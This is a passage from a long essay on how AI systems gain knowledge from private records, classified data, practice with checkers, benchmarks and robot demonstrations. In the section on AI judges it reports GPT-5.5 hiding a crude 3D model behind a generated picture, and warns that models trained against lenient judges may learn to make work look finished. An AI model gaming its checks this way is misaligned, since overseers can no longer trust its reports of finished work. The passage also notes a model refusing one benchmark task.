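A model's weights do stay fixed between rounds of training, but the facts it can use need not. A model can read this morning's stock list as part of its instructions, or query a database while it works. How much that matters depends on how quickly a fact expires. Suppose that facts of a certain kind have a half-life *h*, meaning that half of them are no longer true after that time. The share still true after a time *t* is

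2^(−t/h).

Facts about which machines are idle might have a half-life of one day. Practically none of the facts a model learned in training six months ago would still hold, but 99.95% of readings taken a minute ago would. Facts about how a supplier likes to do business might have a half-life of two years, so 84% would still hold after six months. Training a model on a company's own records, as Thinking Machines proposes, suits knowledge that changes this slowly. The model needs a connection to the factory to keep up with which machines are idle.

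Electricity markets show that a central computer can keep up with a changing economy under some conditions. Streetwise Professor uses electricity as an example, though the post argues that AI is bound by its training data and cannot keep up. In much of the United States, generators submit offers to supply power and buyers submit bids. Both can vary by location and by time period, with periods as short as five minutes. A regional operator uses an optimisation program to choose which power stations will run based on these offers and bids, and revises the schedule as conditions change.

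Electricity auctions combine central computation with live local knowledge. They work partly because electricity is a standard product that meters can measure, and because the same auction repeats. The operator doesn't need to know why a generator's costs have risen, since the owner includes the increase in the offer. Owners who offer too low a price lose money, so they have a reason to monitor their own plant. Shoes and restaurant meals vary in far more ways than electricity, and no meter records whether a customer enjoyed them.

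Broad knowledge from text still helps a system that has such connections. A model trained on text about machine tools can infer what an idle lathe could make, and may identify a use that its owner has missed. But the owner first has to share the information that the lathe is idle. A supermarket chain can give a central AI system a minute-by-minute record of its own shelves, but the system has to estimate what is on a competitor's shelves.

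## How much written knowledge is kept out of training data?

The competitor has an exact list of what is on its shelves but keeps it private. Unlike tacit knowledge, this withheld knowledge is already recorded in words and numbers, so the only barrier to using it in a model is access, which the owner could grant in an afternoon.

### Who withholds what

Companies keep trade secrets, such as the machine settings that Intel copies from one chip factory to the next, which lose their value once competitors have them. They also hold many more emails, support tickets and abandoned plans that nobody wrote for outsiders. Spirit Airlines, an American carrier that stopped flying in May 2026, left about 30 million lines of computer code and, by an early count, 100 million emails. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026), a later court filing put the number at 1.9 billion.

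Governments classify information when they judge that releasing it would harm national security. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that the US Defense Department's paper backlog alone is roughly 140 million pages.

People's private messages are stored on their phones and on the servers of companies such as Meta. Meta can't always read them, because WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can. Hospitals and insurers hold health records that privacy laws stop them from publishing, though these organisations can sometimes train their own models on them. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft and Epic Systems, which makes software for hospitals, described models they had trained on the anonymised histories of 118 million patients.

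Publishers put books and journals behind paywalls, but this barrier is fairly weak because anyone can buy a copy and some developers have obtained copies without paying. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

Drug companies and scientists also leave some disappointing results unpublished. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared journal articles on 12 antidepressants with the files manufacturers had submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency had judged 38 trials positive, and journals had published 37 of them. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only 3 were published in a form that matched the agency's judgment. A model trained on every journal would therefore overestimate how well the drugs work.

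Other failures are never documented. In 2014 Annie Franco and colleagues followed up 221 social science experiments and found that researchers had not written up 65% of those with null results. Records of failures can be useful when they exist. In 2016 chemists at Haverford College reported training a model on nearly 4,000 reactions from old laboratory notebooks, including many that had failed. The model's suggestions for making new crystals worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for the chemists' own.

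### Estimates of public and private text

The best-known estimates of how much text exists come from Epoch AI, a research institute. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, first published them in 2022 and later revised them to describe 2024. For the indexed web, which search engines can find, they estimated about 250 billion pages with 7,000 bytes of plain text each, and four bytes to a token:

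250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

Allowing for the uncertainty in each number raised their central estimate to 510 trillion. They estimated private text more roughly.

| Store of text | Trillions of tokens | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Indexed web | 510 (95% interval 130 to 2,100) | Google's index is a fair guide to its size |
| Closed platforms, such as Facebook | About 760 | A platform's share of text matches its share of web traffic |
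| Instant messages | Over 1,000 | People send 100 billion a day on Meta's apps |
| Email | About 625 in one year | One email in ten is unique |

Closed platforms and instant messages together hold about three and a half times as much text as the indexed web. But the figure for platforms is an average of four estimates that range from 140 trillion to 3,000 trillion. The figure for messages seems too low, because Villalobos and colleagues counted an average message of 5.66 words as 4.5 tokens. By their own rule of 0.8 words to a token, the average message should be about seven tokens.

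Email affects the estimate most. The 625 trillion tokens of email cover one year, while the other figures are totals over many years. If people kept ten years of email, it would exceed 6,000 trillion tokens, and private text would be about fifteen times the size of the indexed web. None of these figures includes company documents, classified files or medical records. Private text is therefore probably several times larger than public text, but nobody knows the ratio with any precision.

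Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the stock of public text around 2028. Adding text from platforms and messages would postpone that by only about a year and a half, because the largest training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year.

### Why volume is a poor guide to value

The amount of text kept out of training data is a poor measure of how much useful knowledge is missing. The combination of a safe with 10,000 possible settings carries only about 13.3 bits of information (log₂ 10,000), but someone without it can't open the door. A billion forwarded newsletters may add nothing to what a model already knows. Villalobos and colleagues thought that even with public web text, developers could remove duplicates and then discard 60% to 90% of what remained without making their models much worse.

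Official counts of classified documents contain much repetition. American officials made 39,240 original classification decisions in fiscal 2016, according to *Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President* (Price, 2017). In each, an official judged that new information was secret. Officials also made 55,206,368 derivative decisions, about 1,400 for every original one, in which they put already classified information into another document.

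The numbers of original and derivative classification decisions don't move together. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Report to the President 2004* gives 351,150 original decisions, which create new secrets, and about 15.3 million derivative ones. By 2016, the annual number of original decisions had fallen by 89%, while derivative decisions had risen 3.6-fold, partly because agencies had begun to count emails and other electronic documents more fully. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that in many cases the vast majority of the classified material is probably not very sensitive.

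Spirit's archive is small by the standards of AI training. At 50 words per email, 100 million emails would contain about 6 billion tokens, and 1.9 billion emails would contain about 120 billion. Even the larger figure is less than 1% of the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train its Llama 3 models in 2024. Google still agreed to pay $10 million for the archive, because public text contains few complete records of people doing office work.

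*报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), an article by the Chinese financial news service 财联社, gives an example of such a record. It includes a support ticket about an employee who can't log in to a website, a chat in which engineers discuss possible causes, an email with the solution, and the change in the code archive that fixed the problem. A published manual might contain the solution, but it would leave out the guesses the engineers rejected.

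Nick Heiner, who builds practice environments for AI agents at the data company Surge AI, thinks variety matters more than size. He told MIT Technology Review that one company's chat history can be worth more than another's chats, emails and calendars combined. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026) adds that no company has released tests comparing real records with other training data. Prices therefore reflect what buyers hope to gain, which may differ from what they get.

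### The market in company records

The sale of Spirit Airlines' data shows how private records can enter a training corpus, and how much may be removed first. Google outbid the data company Mercor in the airline's bankruptcy auction in August 2026. The flight attendants' union objected, and 121 members of Congress criticised the deal. Google then agreed to exclude employees' medical data, drug tests, identity documents, and safety and disciplinary records, and to let an independent assessor check that the rest no longer identified anyone. A judge approved the sale on 17 November (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google*). The exclusions protect the staff, but a model might have learned more about running an airline from the safety records than from most of the emails.

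Smaller sales have become common. SimpleClosure, which helps failed startups wind down, added data sales to its services in April 2026 and has since handled more than 150 such sales. One founder received about $25,000 for his company's code and expected about $15,000 more for its chats and documents. Brokers approach healthy companies too. Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026) describes offers of $350,000 to $1.8 million for internal files. In their emails, the brokers also cited over $45 billion in spending by AI labs on private data, a figure they had an incentive to exaggerate.

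Some companies refuse to sell their records, and others may lack the right to. Mercor offered up to $300,000 for the records of Warmly, a startup whose sale to a larger company had just been announced, but Warmly's founder refused. SpaceX considered buying customer records from failed startups to train its Grok models. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models*, pointed out that in Europe a failed company can't sell data it never had a right to.

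AI developers also approach the people who did the work. OpenAI and a training-data company, Handshake AI, have asked contractors to upload real files from past and current jobs, along with the original request for each piece of work, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*. Contractors get a tool for removing confidential details, but they may not recognise everything a former employer considers secret. Storyboard18 reports that lawyers see a serious risk in relying on contractors' judgement. Google has offered to pay some Android developers for the code behind their apps and for abandoned projects, while letting them keep the rights.

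### Reading a file and learning from it

A model can use a document without retaining anything from it. When an employee asks about a contract, software places the contract's text before the question, and the model works from both. If θ stands for the model's weights, D for the documents and q for the question, then

answer = f(θ, D, q).

Each client can supply different documents to a model without changing its weights. Training on documents does change the weights, and the new weights may then help everyone who uses them.

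| Arrangement | Where the knowledge ends up | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| A model reads a client's files | In the text supplied for that job | That client |
| A company trains its own copy of a model on its records | In the weights of the copy | That company |
| A developer buys records and trains its main model on them | In the weights of the main model | All the developer's customers |

Most business use is of the first kind. OpenAI, for example, promises not to train on its business customers' data unless they agree. In 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to files and databases, and other developers adopted it. Publishers are opening some paywalled work in the same way. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) mentions an academic publisher that lets AI research products look things up in selected books. OpenMined's *No,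 AI hasn't run out of data* argues from such developments that private data used in context will matter more as public web data runs out.

A model that works for ten thousand companies may read all their trade secrets, but it can't combine them, because each copy has access only to its own client's files. This matters for claims about how much power AI gains from broad knowledge. The separation depends on contracts and software, and it would end if a developer stored clients' files and later trained on them, or if copies of the model passed information to one another.

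Reading a large archive also differs from training on it. A model that could take in a million tokens at once would have to read 6 billion tokens of email in about 6,000 batches, so in practice it searches for what seems relevant. In the experiment where a model identified an unnamed city as Paris from scattered distances, it had trained on all of the distances. A model that searches may never see two related emails together if nothing prompts it to look for the second.

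### Models on classified networks

Governments have begun to give models access to secrets too. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals that let seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and SpaceX, put their AI on classified systems, according to Associated Press' *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (2026). Anthropic's models were already on classified systems, but Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed about whether the company could restrict their use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models by September.

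Until 2026, AI companies' models could read classified data but not learn from it. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan to train copies of the models on this data in secure data centres. The Defense Department would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would need security clearance to see any of it. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* specifies that these would be separate military versions, so their training would not add secrets to the models that the public uses. Within the government, a model could still reveal secrets to users who lack permission to see them, because a filing system can check a user's permission to open each report, but nobody can attach such a check to each fact in a model's weights.

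Deploying a model inside an institution doesn't by itself give it access to the institution's files, either. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The unclassified military platform, GenAI.mil, couldn't read the official's inbox, and the official couldn't build agents on it.

### What secrecy can protect

Secrecy works better for facts that somebody chose than for facts about nature or mathematics. In the early 1970s, three employees of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. The agency kept this secret until 1997, but American academics published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977. Those academics could not have worked out GCHQ's own keys, because a good key is a random number.

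Outsiders can also assemble a secret from public fragments. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from published sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information from someone else. Like the three young physicists at Livermore, Morland showed that a determined reader could work out much of the design, but nobody built a bomb from his article.

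A Pentagon pilot programme will use AI to help decide what to classify. Wallin warned Lawrence that if the programme speeds up the release of documents, an adversary may be able to infer a secret from several that are harmless on their own. An official who reviews one page can't remember everything else the government has released. A language model may have been trained on most of it, so it could help an adversary find such combinations or help the official catch them first.

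Inference often produces several plausible answers, though, and secrecy makes it hard to tell which is right. A model might correctly suggest that a factory uses one of four catalysts, but someone would have to test all four or get the factory's records to find out which.

Anonymised data has a similar weakness. Google has promised not to try to identify Spirit's employees, but Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs a privacy company, told Smalley that each time someone copies or licenses such data, another person gets a chance to combine the details and identify people.

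Leaks can expose secret documents without anyone having to infer their contents. In 2010 WikiLeaks began publishing about 250,000 American diplomatic cables, and copies have remained online, where anyone assembling a training corpus can find them. Thieves can also expose secrets, and the owner may not notice, because copying a file leaves the original in place. But a document contains only what its author put in it, and Soviet engineers still had years of work to do even with Fuchs's description of the American bomb.

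Keeping secrets is also expensive. The American classification system cost an estimated $18.39 billion a year, according to an official report for fiscal 2017 that infoDOCKET summarised. Secrecy also keeps information from officials' colleagues and allies who could use it, and therefore from any AI system that works for those colleagues.

Many secrets have to last only a short time. A company's bid in an auction is valuable to its rivals only until the bidding closes. A weapon design may need protection for fifty years, which gives other people far longer to leak it, infer it or discover it.

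## Can AI gain unwritten professional skill by practising on a computer?

Someone who cannot get a company's secret recipe can still experiment until they find one that works. Reinforcement learning lets a model do something similar on a computer. The model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

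In one common version, the model attempts the same problem several times. Suppose it writes a program eight times and two of the programs pass their tests. A pass scores 1 and a failure 0, so the average score is 0.25. When a model learns from text, its penalty is −log *p* for each token. Here the penalty for each attempt is

−(score − average) × log *p*,

where *p* is the probability the model gave to that whole attempt. For the two passes the bracket is 0.75, so reducing the penalty makes such attempts more likely. For the six failures it is −0.25, which makes them less likely. Nobody has to explain what the good attempts had in common, and no document has to contain it.

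The checker gives the model a second source of information, so the limit on what it can learn from text no longer applies. But each pass or fail carries at most one bit, and that much only when the model passes about half the time. If it passes once in a thousand attempts, each result carries about 0.011 bits on average. If all eight attempts fail, every bracket is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Practice therefore suits a model that already succeeds occasionally, and training on a wide range of text brings a model to that point in many subjects at once.

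### Where checking is cheap

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that AI will soon learn mostly by practising. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They think that imitating people makes a model competent at many things but rarely better than people, and that developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the sources of human data that could improve a strong model.

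Their main recent example is AlphaProof, the first program to win a medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years. It then generated about 100 million more, a thousand for every human one, by working with software that checks proofs. Programming and games suit the same method, because a computer can quickly run a test or count the points, and the result is hard to dispute.

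For other work, Silver and Sutton propose rewards based on what happens after the model acts. An expert who judges a cake recipe on paper can reward only recipes they already appreciate. If people eat the cake and report whether they liked it, the model can discover a good recipe that the expert would have rejected. Silver and Sutton list many other signals a model could learn from, including exam results, profits and energy use.

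Such signals exist, but many are slow and hard to interpret. A model that gives health advice may wait months for a client's resting heart rate to change, and the cause could be something else, such as the client starting to cycle to work. Silver and Sutton accept that earlier systems mastered games but did not progress to open-ended problems. They expect better results now because models can already use computers and reason about a wide range of tasks. But their examples of machines outdoing people come mainly from games and other tasks with a clear score.

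### The Riemann hypothesis

The most striking result in a field with cheap checking came in November 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the function

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers where the sum itself has no finite value. According to the hypothesis, wherever this function equals zero and the real part of *s* lies between 0 and 1, that real part is exactly ½. This limits how irregularly the prime numbers are spread.

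On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after volunteers confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports that Lean's own checker found no errors in any of the 175,187 files, and that another checker found none in the 1,484,729 items the theorems depend on.

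Only the first of the four checks required a mathematician's judgement, and experts had already vetted that statement, which is part of Mathlib, the Lean community's mathematics library. The other three needed computing time. The checking was more complete than any review of a business plan could be, so a mistake anywhere in those 17 million lines would have counted against the proof, even if every mathematician found the argument attractive.

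Polanyi wrote about people who know more than they can tell. The opposite is true of the proof described in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), which is written out in full but not yet fully understood. Torres reports that, according to Alpöge, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has used three AI systems to help draft a guide to the proof in ordinary mathematical style. The guide's second version was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove.

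The proof is also good evidence for the value of breadth, since one number theorist told *Quanta Magazine* that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. But Alpöge had guided Claude for months, so the proof does not show that a model could have chosen the approach by itself. Torres contrasts that guidance with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

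Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Mathematicians leave out steps that they expect a specialist to fill in, but the proof assistant Lean accepts no gaps. Formalising a published proof therefore requires knowledge that seemed too obvious to write down, which Collins calls relational tacit knowledge.

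### Paying experts to build the checker

No program can prove that a legal memo is good, so developers pay lawyers, bankers and other professionals to write practice tasks, each with a scoring guide that lists what a good answer must contain. A second model scores each attempt against the guide, and the score serves as the reward.

Training tasks are mostly private, but some public tests have a similar design. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one called APEX-Agents. Investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote its 480 tasks. One task asks whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law. The model receives a folder containing the relevant files, as well as privacy laws from elsewhere and papers about another client.

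The lawyer who writes such a task passes on some judgement without having to describe it. Choosing the distracting files and deciding which omissions should lose marks both take a sense of what misleads beginners. Like the engineers who corrected XCON's configurations, the lawyer only has to recognise a bad result. Scale AI, which supplies data made by people, expects AI to learn more from interacting with the world and argues that this will require new infrastructure. The company would profit from building it, but someone does have to make the practice tasks.

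A scoring guide still contains only what its writer thought to list. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which describes a test built from real freelance jobs, reports that a piece of design work could meet the criteria in a detailed guide but fall short of professional standards. The team dropped the guides and had three people compare the AI's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

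The three evaluators agreed in 94.4% of judgements, but this is weaker evidence of a shared standard than it seems, because nearly all the AI work failed. Two people who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree 94% of the time. Their comparisons between pairs of AI attempts are more informative. When evaluators judged which attempt was better, or whether the two were equal, they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

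People's judgement is too slow for practice on AlphaProof's scale. Each evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average. At that rate, having three people score each of 100 million attempts would take about 57 million hours, or a year's work for some 28,500 people.

An AI judge would grade practice work faster than people. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes one that opened the files and inspected them as a client might. On the older models used to calibrate it, the judge accepted about as much work as people did. It then accepted 17.9% of the work by a newer model, GPT-5.5, while people accepted 6.25%, so people had rejected at least 65% of what it accepted. A model trained against this judge might learn to make work look finished. GPT-5.5 had already done so in one project, which called for a 3D bathroom design and realistic pictures of it.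 Its 3D model was crude, and it made the convincing picture with an image generator.

The AI judge did rank the models in nearly the right order. The Center also found that results improved when a second AI agent criticised each piece of work and sent it back for revision. So an imperfect checker can help a good deal, as long as people do not treat its approval as the goal.

### Forty-one per cent of freelance projects

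The Remote Labor Index contains 240 projects, including animations, floor plans, product designs and data analysis. Professionals took an average of 28.9 hours to complete each project, at an average cost of $633. An AI's score is the share of projects in which evaluators judge its work at least as good as the professional's. The sources are Mazeika and colleagues, the Center for AI Safety and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

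| Date reported | AI system | Score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus, the best of the first six agents | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

More time and software account for some of the rise. The first agents had an hour for each project, according to Brand and Burnham, and by July they had 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. But Claude Opus 4.5 had scored only about 4% after an earlier extension of the time limit, so the models must also have improved a great deal.

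In the first round, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the work, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. One agent delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes. By July the faults were subtler. Fable 5's pictures of a redesigned engagement ring were attractive, but up close the prongs that hold the stone were careless work.

Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents that could not check and correct their own work, especially when checking meant watching, listening or trying something out. Long projects were no harder for models than short ones. In July, models still could not transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly, yet they finished some digital art and programming in minutes that would take a person hours. That pattern fits the idea that progress depends on feedback,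 because a model can notice when a program crashes, but a model that hears pitch poorly cannot notice a wrong note. Nobody appears to have published a similar analysis of the 58.7% of projects that Fable 5.2 failed.

The index also leaves out much of what makes freelance work hard to write down, because it excludes jobs that involve talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see whether the result succeeds. The professional who had done each job supplied the instructions and files, so someone had already found out what the client wanted. The rising score is therefore strong evidence that models are acquiring craft, but little evidence of whether they can obtain local knowledge. Brand and Burnham expect that when models score highly on such tests, professionals will delegate more and spend more of their time checking, instead of whole jobs disappearing.

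### Is research taste safe from machines?

Researchers often say the hardest part of their work to teach is taste, the sense of which problems and experiments are worth the trouble. According to Axios' *AI's taste test* (2026), some AI optimists and some critics agree that nobody can teach taste to a machine. The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* explains that this seemed plausible because the internet has few records of how researchers chose problems and experiments, and no program can check whether a choice was right.

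*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of this unwritten professional skill with eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. It compares AI models with 24 experts who have experience at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. At least two experts tried each problem. Experts and models worked under the same conditions. They could design experiments and interpret the results, but a separate AI agent, the same for everyone, wrote and ran the code, which kept programming skill out of the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, and last up to 120 hours in all.

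The measure is

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs / computing time the model needs,

where both times run until each reaches the lower of their two final scores. If the expert used all 40 hours and the model matched the result after 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 against the best expert attempt on each problem, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It refused to work on one problem, so the figure covers seven. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months, so the models' speed at matching experts has improved much faster than their ability to surpass them.

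The best experts used their first experiment to measure how much results varied by chance from run to run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. This was their one remaining advantage over Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment to measure the variation. Statistics textbooks recommend the practice, so the model had probably read about it but, like Ryle's chess player who knew the maxims, failed to apply what it had read.

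Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas, using a model to label 540 of the models' submissions. They found no component that was new to the literature in these or in the experts' submissions. The experts combined known methods in 72% of their submissions, and the models did so in most submissions from attempts with a multiplier of at least 0.5. In weaker attempts, the models mostly followed an existing recipe.

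Having a clear score mattered more. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from the models on four of the problems, the multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. With only four problems, neither fall was statistically significant, and the experts in the comparison had been able to see their scores. Still, researchers at the frontier seldom have a reliable score to follow, so the headline figure probably overstates how well Opus 5.5 would compare with experts there.

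TasteVal does not test the choice of problem. *IdeaTaste* (2026) addresses it by comparing more than 90,000 research proposals from six models with what human researchers went on to publish. The models reached about 26% of the human level in matching the papers that researchers cited, and 18% in matching their ideas. They chose the right topics but seldom the same concrete approach. A good idea that no one else had would also score badly on this measure. But expert reviewers who did not know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to the AI ideas that no human paper shared, so most of these were probably not overlooked opportunities.

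Thinking for longer may not help with such choices. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested models at points in long tasks where the work could go in different directions, and found that more reasoning did not change their accuracy. The evidence that one direction was better seemed to appear only later in the task. In TasteVal, by contrast, Opus 5.0 tended to do better when it reasoned more between experiments, perhaps because it had new results to reason about.

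Training a model to choose problems is hard for the same reason. A researcher may not know for years whether a problem was worth solving. Experts can give an opinion immediately, but their opinions are a noisy reward. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and estimates that experienced researchers agree with its answers 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

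Models have now acquired one part of research taste, the ability to design the next experiment and learn from it, at least where results come back within hours. People are still clearly better at choosing which problem to work on, and even experts get little feedback on that choice.

### What an employee learns on the job

Another objection, from Silver and Sutton, is that language models usually work in short episodes and carry little or nothing from one to the next. A person's experience continues for years, and what happened last month affects what they do today. After two years in a job, an employee knows which supplier exaggerates and which report the director reads. A model that has done the same job for two years may start each day without any such knowledge, however skilled it was when its training ended. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning.

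A model can draw on its earlier practice if its history stays in its input. Fable 5 accepts up to a million tokens of input, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. An agent that reads and writes 100,000 tokens a day would reach that limit in ten working days, and two years of work would come to about 50 million tokens. Long inputs are therefore better suited to learning within a project than over a career, though a project can be long enough for real learning. In TasteVal, 43% of Fable 5.1's attempts were still improving after 30 of their 40 hours of computing, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

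Over longer periods, an agent can keep notes. Anthropic gave its models files to save what they learned while playing *Slay the Spire*, a card game that players usually lose many times before they win. The files improved Fable 5's results three times as much as they improved the older Opus 4.8's, which suggests that models are getting better at deciding what to write down and using it later. A game with fixed rules is an easy setting for this, because earlier lessons remain true.

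An agent that relies on notes faces the problem of unwritten knowledge again, because it can save only what it notices and manages to express. When it opens the file the next day, it is like a technician with a manual. It does have an advantage over Xerox's technicians in sharing what it learns, because anyone with permission can give a useful note to a thousand copies of the model at once, and no copy has a reason to withhold a trick.

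Further training is the closest equivalent to how an employee learns on the job, since it changes the model's weights and can instil habits that no note describes. It works less well with the limited experience a single job provides. A person can learn a lasting lesson from one embarrassing mistake, but reinforcement learning usually takes many attempts, and a finance department closes its annual accounts only once a year. New training can also damage old skills, so a developer has to test the model again after each change.

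Developers can partly make up for this by building a simulated finance department where a model can close the accounts thousands of times, but the simulation will contain only the difficulties its builders knew about. If enough clients agreed to share their records, developers could also train a model each year on ten thousand sets of real annual accounts, far more than any accountant sees in a career.

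## Can machines learn physical skill from video and robots?

Developers can use real accounts in a simulated finance department, but nobody can yet simulate exactly how wet dough sticks to a baker's hands. To teach machines physical skills, developers also use videos of people at work and recordings of robots' movements.

A video of a baker shows where his hands go and what happens to the dough. It therefore captures some of his somatic tacit knowledge, but it doesn't record how hard he presses, what his fingers feel or which signals his nerves send to his muscles. Force alone can decide whether a movement works. To hold a glass between two fingers, each finger has to press with a force of at least

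F = mg / (2μ),

where *m* is the mass of the glass, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) and μ measures how well the fingers grip. With a μ of 0.5, a full glass weighing 400 grams needs about 3.9 newtons from each finger. If the glass is wet and μ falls to 0.2, it needs 9.8 newtons, but the two grips could look the same on film.

A model can sometimes estimate force from its effects, such as how far a thumb sinks into dough. It has less visible evidence of force when someone tightens a steel bolt, because the bolt barely changes shape. Ordinary video is also two-dimensional, and the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg considers it extremely difficult to recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from it. He expects no solution in the foreseeable future (*Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, 2025).

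### Copying demonstrations

A robot can record the commands that video omits. In teleoperation, a person steers a robot by remote control through a job such as folding a towel, over and over, while a computer stores the camera images and the position of every motor. Developers then train a model to predict the person's next command from the current image. In the simplest version, the penalty is

(predicted command − recorded command)².

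Suppose half the operators steer the arm to the left of a vase and half to the right. The prediction with the lowest average penalty is a path between the two, so the arm hits the vase. Many newer models avoid this by learning the range of movements people make and choosing one of them.

Small errors can also build up. A slightly wrong movement leaves the arm in a position that no operator recorded, where the model's next prediction is likely to be worse. Operators who always do the job well record no examples of how to recover.

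Developers therefore look for failures. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), from the American robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes how the company's partners adapt its models to their own machines. They record demonstrations, train the model, test it on the robot, and use the failures to decide what to record next. After four days, the startup Almond had a two-armed robot smoothing the rough edges of spacers used in its own assembly. The announcement gives no success rates, so it is better evidence that the method is quick to try than that the results are reliable.

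### From instructions to movements

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, combines robot recordings with what a model has learned from text and pictures. Developers usually start with a model that can already describe pictures, then train it further on the recordings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes robot commands as a special type of language, which a VLA learns to produce much as a chatbot produces words. When someone asks the robot to put a cup in the sink, the model uses the instruction and camera images to produce a short series of movements. The robot carries them out, and the process repeats with new camera images.

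Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) introduced a robot model in April. It combines a language model of four billion weights with a smaller network that generates the motions, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Training on text and pictures can help a robot recognise a kind of cup it has never handled, but the model still has to learn from physical examples how to pick one up.

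Words can help a robot a lot once it has some basic skills. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup*, a researcher describes an early test in which π0.7 succeeded with an air fryer 5% of the time. The researchers spent about half an hour improving their explanation of the task, and the success rate rose to 95%. This is one researcher's account of a single task, but it adds to Ryle's point about recipes by suggesting that someone who can already handle a pan may need only a better recipe. The robot could evidently make the movements but lacked something its instructors could have told it and had not.

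### Learning from human hands

Video of people is much more plentiful than robot recordings, but it contains no motor commands. One approach is to track a person's hand in three dimensions and use its path as the target for a robot's gripper. Another is to train a network to compress the change between two frames into a short code. A second model learns to predict these codes from the first frame, then learns from a smaller set of robot recordings which commands produce each change. *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026) surveys this field.

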